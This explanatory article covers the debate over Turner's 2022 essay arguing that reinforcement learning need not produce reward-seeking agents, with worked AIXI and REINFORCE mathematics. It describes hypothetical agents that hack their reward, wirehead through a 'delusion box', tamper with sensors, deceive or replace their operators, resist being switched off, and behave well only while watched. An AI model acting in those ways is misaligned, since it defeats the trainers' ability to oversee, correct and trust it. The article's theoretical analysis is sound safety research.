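# The 2022 claim that reinforcement learning does not produce reward maximizers

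## Reinforcement learning and the question the essay raised

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used it on game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, chatbots and coding agents. In July 2022 the researcher Alex Turner published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner believed that many researchers expected a sufficiently clever system trained to get reward to end up wanting reward. He argued that this does not follow and will usually be false. People who work on AI safety were still arguing about the claim in 2026, by which time most of the evidence came from language models, which the essay hardly discusses.

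### A robot that picks up trash

Suppose a company wants a robot that keeps an office floor clean. The robot has wheels, an arm, a camera, and a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. Each time the robot drops a piece of trash in the bin, a person nearby presses a button and the training program records a reward of one. Otherwise it records zero.

Turner's essay contains nearly this case, and the trash robot was already a familiar example in the field. In the opening chapter of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of a robot that must decide whether to look for more trash in another room or head back to its charger. According to *We Can Sort Things Out*, an article on the engineering site Hackster, a team at Google Research used reinforcement learning for a fleet of 23 real robots that roamed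 the company's offices and moved misplaced items between the recycling, compost and trash bins.

The robot's policy is its network, viewed as a rule that turns camera images into movements of the wheels and arm. Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of a reinforcement learning agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. An episode is one attempt at the task. Here it might start with litter scattered over the floor and end when the floor is clear or ten minutes have passed. The person then scatters the litter again.

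At the start of training the robot flails. Eventually it knocks a paper cup into the bin, the person presses the button, and the training program makes small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an image. These changes make the actions that came before the press somewhat more likely in similar situations. Over thousands of episodes the robot learns to tidy competently. Two complications matter for the later dispute. First, the robot has to explore: it must sometimes do things it does not yet favour, because the button can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred. Second, reward usually arrives late. The robot sees the cup, rolls over to it, grips it and carries it across the room, all for a reward of zero, before dropping it in the bin brings a reward of one. Many methods therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much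 reward is still to come from a given situation. Holding a cup over the bin has a high value even though nobody has pressed the button yet.

Once the company is satisfied, it stops training, copies the network into a few hundred robots and ships them to customers. This is called deployment. The weights no longer change after that. An agent with this kind of training cut-off keeps choosing actions but no longer learns from the results. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, contrasts this with humans, who keep learning as they act throughout their lives. Some AI systems also keep learning after release, which blurs the line between training and deployment.

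Customers have no button to press, so after deployment there may be no reward at all, in the sense of a number that some program records. "The robot wants reward" therefore has to mean that the network internally represents something like the button press or the high score, and that it chooses actions to pursue what it represents, whether or not anyone still records a reward.

### Two readings of a textbook sentence

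The field's ordinary language makes it easy to miss the difference between an agent's goal and what training does to the agent. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's "sole objective" is to collect as much reward as it can over time, which sounds like a description of its goal. In the same paragraph they call the reward signal "the primary basis for altering the policy", which sounds like a description of how the training program changes the agent.

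The two are compatible if "agent" means the network and training program combined. Engineers then set this combined system the problem of maximizing reward, and it works on that problem by changing the policy. But the customer receives only the network. Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it and a field of study, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods leads to confusion. Turner quotes their definition of the subject at the start of his essay and, in a footnote, counts them among those who expect very capable policies to pursue reward. That is a severe reading, but the chapter offers some support for it, because Sutton and Barto also attribute explicit goals to all reinforcement learning agents and explain the agents' choices by the reward those choices will bring.

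### With and without a model of the world

Only some reinforcement learning systems are built to plan. A model-based method gives the robot a model that forecasts what will happen after a possible action, often including the reward. The robot can then compare courses of action before moving, and might find that the route past the desks reaches the bin sooner than the route past the door. A model-free method has no such model, and the robot learns by trial and error alone which motor command to produce from a camera image. The difference bears on what a robot might want, because a planner that ranks its options by forecast reward is pursuing reward in a fairly literal way. Some model-free methods come close to this, because the robot learns to estimate the future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly,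 making rewarded actions more probable, and the resulting robot need not consult any estimate of reward when it acts. In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods. However, "model-based" and "model-free" describe only what engineers build in, and a large network trained without a model may still learn to predict and plan internally if that earns more reward.

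### Language models come to reinforcement learning already trained

Before it receives any rewards, a language model goes through a long stage called pretraining, in which a program adjusts the network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document. Developers then apply reinforcement learning to make it useful. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and the training program makes the choices that led to high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, but more often it is a second model trained to imitate people's judgments, or a program that, for instance, runs the model's code against a set of tests. The language model is the policy, and each fragment of text it produces is an action. An episode can be a single reply or, for a coding agent, hours of work and hundreds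 of commands.

If the trash robot's network starts from random weights, it has no concept of a person, a button or a reward. Any such concept has to form during training, and by then the network may already have good habits for finding cups. A language model has already been trained on text that includes reinforcement learning textbooks, fiction about machines that cheat their makers, and long discussions of how examiners mark. It can therefore represent the thought "the grader will probably like this" before it receives any reward. Turner acknowledged this gap in 2022, writing in *Reward is not the optimization target* that pretraining changes the starting point "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze".

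### What does the trained robot want?

In this debate, a system wants an outcome if its choices steer toward that outcome across many circumstances, including ones that never came up in training, and if it finds another route when the usual one is blocked. Wanting in this sense does not require feelings.

By that standard, the same training could produce quite different robots. One might want a clean floor, and would look for the bin if somebody moved it to the corridor. Another might want the reward and tidy in order to get it. A third might want neither in any clear sense and just have a set of habits, such as rolling toward crumpled shapes and opening the gripper over dark round openings. Those habits would tidy any room resembling the training room, but elsewhere they could lead the robot to drop a cup into an umbrella stand. A real network could also be a mixture of these. Watching the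 robot during training does little to distinguish these cases, because the cup landing in the bin, the press of the button and the number in the log always occur together.

The differences appear when the robot can get reward without finishing the task. Suppose the person leaves the button on a low table, and the robot has become capable enough to understand what it does. Turner agrees that AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a reinforcement learner that by definition picks the actions with the highest expected reward, would press the button. But he denies that this is much evidence about what a trained network would do. He argues that training has strengthened whatever in the network led to trash going into the bin, and that if thoughts about the button played no part in that, the robot has no evident reason to start acting on them now. He uses "reward optimizer" for a system that would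 reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, and he predicts that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce one.

### The essay and its author

Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he had done his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had still believed that trained agents try to maximize reward. His doctoral work included proofs that, in many environments and for most reward functions, the best possible policy tends to keep many options available. Other researchers used this result to argue that advanced AI would seek power. Turner has since said that the papers containing these proofs implicitly treated reward as the agent's goal.

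Turner opens the essay by crediting many conversations with Quintin Pope, who had challenged Turner's assumptions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and says he is not sure which of them had the idea. The two were then developing shard theory, which describes trained systems and people as collections of motives that different situations activate, with no single fixed goal behind them. Turner published the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and on LessWrong, the larger forum connected to it. The essay ranks fifth among 168 eligible posts in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, LessWrong's tally of its users' votes on that year's posts.

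By January 2023 Turner was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In July 2026 he explained in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had resigned from the company over its contract with the Pentagon. He had done safety research there for more than two years, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

### When reward and task come apart

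The question matters in practice mainly because reward rarely matches what people want perfectly. If it always did, a robot that wanted reward and a robot that wanted a clean floor would do the same things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people who specify rewards tend to mix what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The person with the button might start pressing it whenever the robot picks something up, reasonably believing that picking things up leads to binning them. A robot could then score very well by repeatedly lifting and dropping the same cup.

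Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, formally defined this kind of failure. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what people care about, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor results by the true measure. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Their definition leaves open what the trained system wants. By optimizing, they mean running a search process that yields a series of candidate policies, such as the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights. The cup-dropping robot fits the definition whether it wants button presses, has come to like lifting cups, or just acts out of habit.

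What the robot does next depends on what it wants. Suppose the person cannot see under the rug, and the robot sometimes earned a reward during training for trash it had swept there. A robot that wants reward will use the rug whenever the person cannot check, stop once somebody installs a camera under it, and start again if the camera fails. A robot that has picked up a habit of sweeping things under rugs will probably carry on in front of the camera, where its owner can notice and retrain it. A robot that wants a clean floor, including the part under the rug, should leave the rug alone if it understands the situation, although the rewards for using the rug would have made it less likely to learn that goal. Even a robot that wants a clean floor might behave badly, for example by throwing out papers that somebody had spread on the carpet to sort.

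If capable systems will want reward, developers need a reward that is safe to pursue to the limit, and they need to keep the system from gaining control of how it is assigned. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner instead advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask which habits of thought a given schedule of rewards will build. He extended this argument in a second essay that December. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarized the essay as a criticism of a common alignment plan, in which developers capture what they want in a loss function (a score that training is meant to lower, unlike a reward, which it is meant to raise), train the system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. Turner held that every step of that plan contains either an unnecessary difficulty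 or an unnecessary assumption.

It also matters how far developers can rely on what they see before release. A robot that wants reward has good reason to tidy well while the person with the button is attentive and hard to fool. It could do excellently in testing, but that would be little evidence of how it would behave in a building where the button is unguarded.

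## The older picture of AI as a reward maximizer

The robot that tidies only until the button is unguarded has an exact theoretical counterpart in AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in the early 2000s at the Swiss research institute IDSIA. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough that people could derive what a supremely intelligent reinforcement learner would do, at a time when they had nothing like one to observe. Writers on AI risk drew on those derivations for years.

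### AIXI, term by term

AIXI exchanges signals with an environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle it acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about how the environment works. To deal with this, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies the predictions: consider every computer program that could have produced the signals so far, and trust the short ones more. Decision theory supplies the choice: take the action with the highest expected payoff, given those predictions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the result in one line:

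$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one way the world might work. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and AIXI's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, $U$ prints the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ that such a world would produce. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the sequence under consideration, including everything AIXI has already seen. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, favours simple worlds. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI learns by elimination, because a program that predicts something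 that does not happen is permanently dropped from the sum.

The square brackets contain the sum of rewards from the current cycle, $k$, to the last cycle of AIXI's lifetime, $m$. To their left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum represents AIXI then taking the best action available, much as a chess player thinks through moves and replies. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

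Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot, and only two programs still fit its experience. The bin program gives reward when trash lands in the bin, and the button program gives reward when the button is pressed. Both fit because the person has always pressed the button when trash landed in the bin. The bin program is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight, which gives it a probability of 80 per cent and the button program 20 per cent. An hour of tidying would earn 30 rewards under either program. An hour of pressing the button would earn nothing if the bin program is right and 3,600 if the button program is right, for an average of 720. AIXI therefore chooses to press the button, even if it has never touched it before and no matter how much success it has had with trash.

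AIXI's goal is reward only because $r$ is the term in the bracket. If the bracket held a count of clean floor tiles instead, the same formula would describe an agent that pursues clean floors. Hutter chose reward deliberately. In 2003 he wrote that "the goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards", and explained that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate what counts as good.

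AIXI is uncomputable, because no machine can finish a sum over all possible programs. Hutter also defined a restricted version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, but its computing time still grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$. In 2012 he reported that a rougher approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance. Those programs had no way to reach their own reward signal, so researchers could only theorize about what a reward maximizer would do with such access.

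### Deriving wireheading

In AI, wireheading means obtaining reward by taking control of the process that produces it. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to stimulate themselves. In later experiments, rats crossed an electrified grid to get to the lever and neglected food and sleep.

Hutter doubted that AIXI would hack its own reward system. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for the state of its battery and body and partly by a teacher, and considered how it would behave in society. He asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answered "likely no", because the robot would soon die and collect little reward over the long run. He also listed the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward.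 His answer about drugs does not suggest that AIXI would be uninterested in easy reward, and his objection would not apply if the robot could hack the signal safely.

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Engineers may intend the reward to represent a clean floor, but such an agent would treat cleaning the floor as only one way to get reward. Dewey proposed building "value learners" instead, which treat what they observe as evidence about an unknown utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) and try to bring about outcomes that score well.

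The best-known derivation appeared the same year, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to change anything the world sends it. The box stands for anything that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

For an agent like AIXI, reward is part of the input, so it can set the box to report the maximum reward, which Ring and Orseau fix at 1, in every cycle. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Call that probability $p$, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $p$, since with probability $p$ it yields a reward of 1. Leaving the box alone is worth less than $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, even if the agent would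 get full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when $p > p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 may not use it until it is 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be. This is a mild assumption for AIXI, because exploration changes only what AIXI believes, but in a real training run exploration also changes the agent itself.

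Ring and Orseau put three other ideal agents through the same test: one that pursues a fixed goal, one that tries to predict its inputs, and one that tries to learn as much about the world as possible. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box constantly, since faked inputs would teach it nothing. The goal-seeking agent fails even though reward plays no part in its goal. Ring and Orseau defined that goal in terms of what the agent observes, so a faked observation satisfies it as well as a real one. The wireheading comes from a goal that refers to the agent's inputs, of which reward is the most obvious example.

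They then allowed the world to overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because with the box set to 1, only losing its code can still lower its reward. A wireheading agent would then have reason to guard itself against anyone who might switch it off, so it could be dangerous as well as useless. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

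Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the matter to a comparison between two formulas. They considered an agent that takes one action $a$, which leads to a state of the world $s$ and an observed reward $r$. A reinforcement learning agent and a utility agent, which cares about the state itself, would value the action as follows:

$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} r\, B(r \mid s) \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} u(s)\, B(s \mid a)$$

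Here $B$ is the agent's own estimate of how likely something is, and $u(s)$ is how good the state is. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If an honest move gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, both formulas value that move at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The program could instead rewire its sensor to read "win" for ever while it loses the game. The reinforcement learning formula values this at 1, but the utility formula values it at −1 because $r$ does not appear in it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers its users the most pleasant delusions available, which a reinforcement learning agent would enter and a utility agent would not.

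They also write that a moderately intelligent chess agent will try to win and that a sufficiently intelligent one will see that it can tamper with its sensors. In the formula, greater intelligence changes only $B$, the quality of the agent's predictions. The $r$ is there from the start, when the agent is not yet intelligent enough to pursue it except by playing chess.

Utility agents are hard to build in practice because somebody has to write down $u$, and nobody knows how to do that for a goal such as making people happy. Bill Hibbard, who proposed them, defines $u$ over the agent's model of the world, so the agent also needs an accurate model. He replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would fail anyway, in much simpler ways than wireheading. Everitt and Hutter's design uses reward as evidence about the right utility function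 and rules out actions that the agent estimates would make this evidence misleading. How to specify the agent's initial beliefs robustly remained an open problem.

### From ideal agents to warnings about real ones

These are sound results about agents that choose actions by a formula with reward in it. Outside the theory papers, people soon applied them to reinforcement learning in general. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, refers to "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". The footnote cites Dewey, as well as Ring and Orseau, on the danger that such an agent will hijack its reward, but they were writing about ideal agents. Its purpose was to set reinforcement learning aside, on the grounds that an agent with no model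 of itself might be unable to protect or improve its own hardware and so might never become superintelligent.

The most influential version of this picture is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One chapter covers the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue its makers' goals. *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists reinforcement learning among the methods Bostrom considers, alongside writing values out by hand and breeding agents by artificial evolution. Bostrom observed that a reinforcement learner often builds up an evaluation function, as when a backgammon program learns to score positions. In his view, this improves how the agent pursues its final goal without changing the goal, which, so far as the agent has one, is to maximize future reward. The agent receives reward as a special kind of percept, so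 if its model of the world is good enough to suggest seizing the source of that percept, it is likely to do so, which is called wireheading.

The argument closely resembles Ring and Orseau's, but Bostrom applied it to learning methods that people were using. He acknowledged that the idea of a final goal might not apply to every reinforcement learner, and he said that wireheading would depend on a sophisticated world model. Later in the book, he wrote more broadly that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that the approach therefore "looks unpromising" as a way to give an AI good values.

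Researchers who had no interest in AI risk wrote in the same way. In an appendix to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes the top search results for "reinforcement learning". In a well-known survey, the agent's job is to find a policy "that maximizes some long-run measure of ...", and another article says that animals "learn to choose actions to obtain rewards and avoid punishments". Textbooks still use such language. In *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, from the third edition of a general AI textbook, the agent must work out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". The safety researcher Steven Byrnes had already remarked that experts sometimes talk sloppily as if these agents plan to maximize future reward, but Turner thought that in many cases the experts meant it.

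Some of the people most worried about AI did not expect training to work that way. But MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, contains one item that sounds like the older picture. Yudkowsky warned that a reward signal from human operators does not reliably show whether an AI did what they wanted, because the AI can also raise the signal by deceiving or replacing them. He concluded that an AI that had learned to want exactly those states of the world that lead to high reward would kill everyone. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, published in January 2023, Turner objected to this passage on the grounds that reward does not have to mark what the trainer values. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs will reward it when its front paws briefly leave the ground. The trainer does not value that brief lift, but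 rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand.

But two items earlier in the same list, Yudkowsky had written that training a system even on a very exact and simple measure "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". His example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly do not have that goal. So the item about reward is best read as a conditional claim that if developers made an AI want reward, the result would be fatal. Yudkowsky did not think anyone knew how to do this. At least one prominent pessimist had therefore rejected the inference from "trained on reward" to "wants reward" a month before Turner's essay came out. His conclusion was much more pessimistic than Turner's, since he thought developers could not rely on instilling any other goal either.

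### Turner against Bostrom

In March 2024, Turner returned to Bostrom in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a retreat memo that he posted online. He quoted the broad passage from *Superintelligence* and called it "nonsense". He wrote that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls how strongly the training program adjusts the network. He also claimed that reinforcement learning had never produced an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. Bostrom had gone on to dismiss reinforcement learning, but developers later used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, into the product people knew. Turner considered this the opposite of what Bostrom had predicted.

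Turner also guessed at where the phrase came from. Control theorists in the 1950s spoke, reasonably, of minimizing cost in their own problems. By the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers were writing that an agent's purpose is to maximize reward, and Turner quotes Michael Littman doing so in 1996. Bostrom repeated it in 2014. Turner argued that no one had ever examined what a method such as PPO does to a large neural network and concluded that the network would come to care about its reward. He said that he too had been misled, and had spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking as a result. His history leaves out the papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau, which gave arguments for expecting wireheading and did not just repeat the phrase.

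In the comments, a critic replied that Turner was attacking a claim Bostrom had not made. Bostrom explicitly refers to algorithms that build an evaluation function and act on it. Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO work differently. A defender of Turner answered that REINFORCE dates from 1992, 22 years before Bostrom's book, so he could have taken it into account. The critic responded that the standard example of reinforcement learning in those years was temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its estimates of future reward by comparing each one with the next.

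The reply is partly right. The systems Bostrom describes do choose by estimated reward, and Turner later noted that his 2022 essay does not cover them, so "nonsense" is too strong. But the reply does not establish Bostrom's conclusion even for those systems. A backgammon program's evaluation function estimates how well a position will turn out, and the program learned it from positions in which winning was the only way to get reward. If a later version came to understand the computer it runs on, its learned estimates might or might not assign a high value to tampering with the score. Bostrom assumes they would, because he takes the final goal to be reward itself and regards the learned estimates as opinions about how to get it. That is true of AIXI by definition, but the backgammon program has only its estimates to act on. The passage Turner quoted is also not limited to particular algorithms,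 so he could reasonably read it as a claim about the field.

### The step from the definition to the trained agent

Turner wrote in 2022 that AIXI will always kill its makers and then wirehead forever, unless they give it something like a constant reward. He denies that systems trained by reinforcement learning turn into AIXI as they improve. The older literature rarely gave an argument that they do. Everitt and Hutter (2018) are an exception, since they state the claim explicitly and give a reason for it in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*.

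Everitt and Hutter's agents are Bayesian. They hold probabilities over ways the world might be, update them correctly on new evidence and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents rarely reason like this, but argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to the Bayesian ideal, so agents may converge on it as they become more intelligent. They also draw a rough link to neural networks. The possible settings of a network's weights resemble a set of hypotheses, and the network's tendency to reach some settings more readily than others resembles a prior belief. However, they warn against over-interpreting Bayesian results for practical agents.

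The reason they give concerns how an agent reasons, but the conclusion about wireheading also requires a premise about what the agent wants. A robot that wants a clean floor has an incentive to predict better and plan more consistently, because that gets floors cleaner. It could come arbitrarily close to the Bayesian ideal and still not press the button. Everitt and Hutter's framework allows for such a robot, since it lets an agent have any utility function. They introduce reward separately, saying that reinforcement learning agents usually optimize a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. This describes AIXI exactly. For a trained network it is a prediction, and the incentive to reason well doesn't support it. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to support it with an argument from explicit assumptions about how an advanced agent would learn.

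AIXI uses $r$ in the rule that selects its actions, whereas the trash robot's $r$ is a number in the training program, and the robot's network may contain nothing that refers to it. Whether the robot acts for the sake of reward depends on how the training program has adjusted the network, and AIXI's formula describes no such adjustments.

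## What the essay claimed and how reward changes a network

Researchers can rarely determine a network's goals from its weights, so Turner defined wanting reward by what an agent chooses. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can't have both. In Turner's example, a bite of pizza sets off a reward signal in the brain, so watching people eat does not show whether they want the pizza or the signal. Given a choice between the signal without the pizza and the pizza without the signal, a reward optimizer will take the signal.

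To count as a reward maximizer, an agent does not have to represent reward internally or search for ways to get more of it. A robot that ran on habit alone would count if its habits reliably took it to an unguarded button and away from the trash. Turner was making a prediction about behaviour, so finding that a network has no inner concept of reward would not be enough to prove him right. The definition also excludes an agent that cares somewhat about reward but more about the task. Turner expected capable agents to have this kind of secondary interest in reward.

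People are a difficult case for the essay's claim. In a footnote, Turner guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it without the pleasure. He took this to suggest that people are weakly motivated by experience, but added that he did not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. A single choice like this is also little evidence of what a person would reliably choose.

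### Three separate claims

Turner numbered two claims in 2022. In one, he held that a reward function is not a kind of utility function and so does not represent how good outcomes are. The other is a prediction that the systems people train will not come to value reward mainly and for its own sake. In December 2025 he wrote that he should have marked out a third claim, which he had made throughout the essay. It is a claim about definitions, that an agent trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily pursue reward.

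Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Even if every trained network turned out to be a reward optimizer, that would not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Someone could also agree with Turner's prediction and still think that a reward function is a good way to write down a goal.

Some people disputed the point about definitions. One reader commented under *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward must by definition be what these agents optimize for, since otherwise they would not be reinforcement learning agents. Turner later said that he had challenged Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk at an alignment workshop, and that Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. Another commenter suspected that the two had misunderstood each other, with Bengio meaning that training searches for a high-reward policy and Turner meaning that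 the resulting policy does not. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about trained policies, but thought Bengio had later backed away from the claim.

### One update, worked through

Turner answered the reader who appealed to the definition with the equation for the simplest policy gradient method, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE. For a single action, the training program changes the weights by

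$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as the weight increases. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a constant engineers choose to keep the steps small, and $r$ is the reward. So the training program computes which weight changes would have made the action more probable, then makes them in proportion to the reward.

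Suppose the trash robot has a cup in front of it and can either grip it or roll past. Its network gives each action a score, and the probability of gripping is

$$\pi(\text{grip}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{grip}}}}{e^{z_{\text{grip}}} + e^{z_{\text{pass}}}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so the probability of gripping is 0.50. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the two scores as the only weights, sets the learning rate to 1, and has the person press the button as soon as the robot grips the cup. The robot happens to grip, so the gradient is +0.5 for the gripping score and −0.5 for the passing score. The reward is 1, so the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of gripping rises to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have left the scores unchanged, because the program multiplies the gradient by the reward. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, and a reward of −1 would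 have lowered it to 0.27.

The robot never receives the reward in this example. The network computes its two probabilities from the camera image, and the training program then uses $r$ to calculate how far to move the weights. Engineers can also feed the reward to the network, but the method does not require this.

Real episodes contain many actions, and the version Turner wrote out covers all of them:

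$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened in one episode, $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, and $J$ is the policy's average total reward. Every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, $R(\tau)$. If the robot circled a desk twice before putting the cup in the bin, the update makes circling the desk more probable as well as gripping the cup. Likewise, when a language model's code passes its tests and earns a single reward of 1, every part of the answer becomes more probable, including the useless parts.

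In his pizza story, Turner wrote that credit assignment identifies which thoughts and decisions were responsible for the reward. Simple REINFORCE does not do this within one episode. It separates useful actions from irrelevant ones only over many episodes. The robot bins the cup about as often whether or not it circles the desk, so the updates that make circling more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel.

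Engineers use such cancellations to make training less noisy. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on these methods, contains a proof that the program can ignore any reward that arrived before the action in question. The proof works because the gradient averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. In the example, the robot at first grips half the time and passes half the time. The gripping score gets +0.5 when it grips and −0.5 when it passes. A reward the robot already has multiplies both by the same number, so on average it contributes nothing.

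For the same reason, the program can subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward, before it multiplies. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 1 for gripping moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, and a reward of 0 moves it to 0.38. A reward of zero can therefore change the network a lot, while a reward equal to the baseline does not change it. PPO, the method used to train many early chatbots, uses this kind of baseline.

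The equation shows that reinforcement learning does not, by definition, require an agent that wants reward. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it works on a policy that consists of two scores and cannot want anything. Turner told his critic that the mathematics does not include "and the agent shall optimize for reward explicitly".

The expected reward, $J$, does appear in the mathematics, and the updates increase it on average, so the training program does optimize reward. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disliked Turner's title because it suggests that there is only one optimization target, when the training algorithm has one and the policy may have another. He compared it to telling biologists that evolution does not optimize for genetic fitness, on the grounds that humans don't. In his footnotes, Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with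 the observation that reward optimizes an agent without the agent necessarily optimizing for reward.

The conclusion also depends on using "reward" to mean the number in the training program. Turner had cited a paper on animal learning as an example of the mistake, because it describes maximizing the expected sum of future rewards as a goal an animal might have. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, replied that the paper uses "reward" to mean how much things such as food are worth to the animal. In that sense, animals trivially pursue reward, and the paper makes no mistake about training. Turner did not accept this reading because he thought the passage was about a signal in the brain.

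### "Cognition-updater" and the November correction

Turner thought the word "reward" had misled people, because in ordinary English a reward is something pleasant that one receives and wants more of. He proposed replacing it with "cognition-updater" and reconsidering the trash robot. In this description, the robot understands that pressing the button will trigger an update that makes it more inclined to press the button in future. Turner wrote that the robot then has no evident reason to press it.

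The exercise is a good way to catch unnoticed assumptions that come from the word "reward". But it cannot show that no network will seek reward, just as calling money "printed paper" does not stop people from wanting it.

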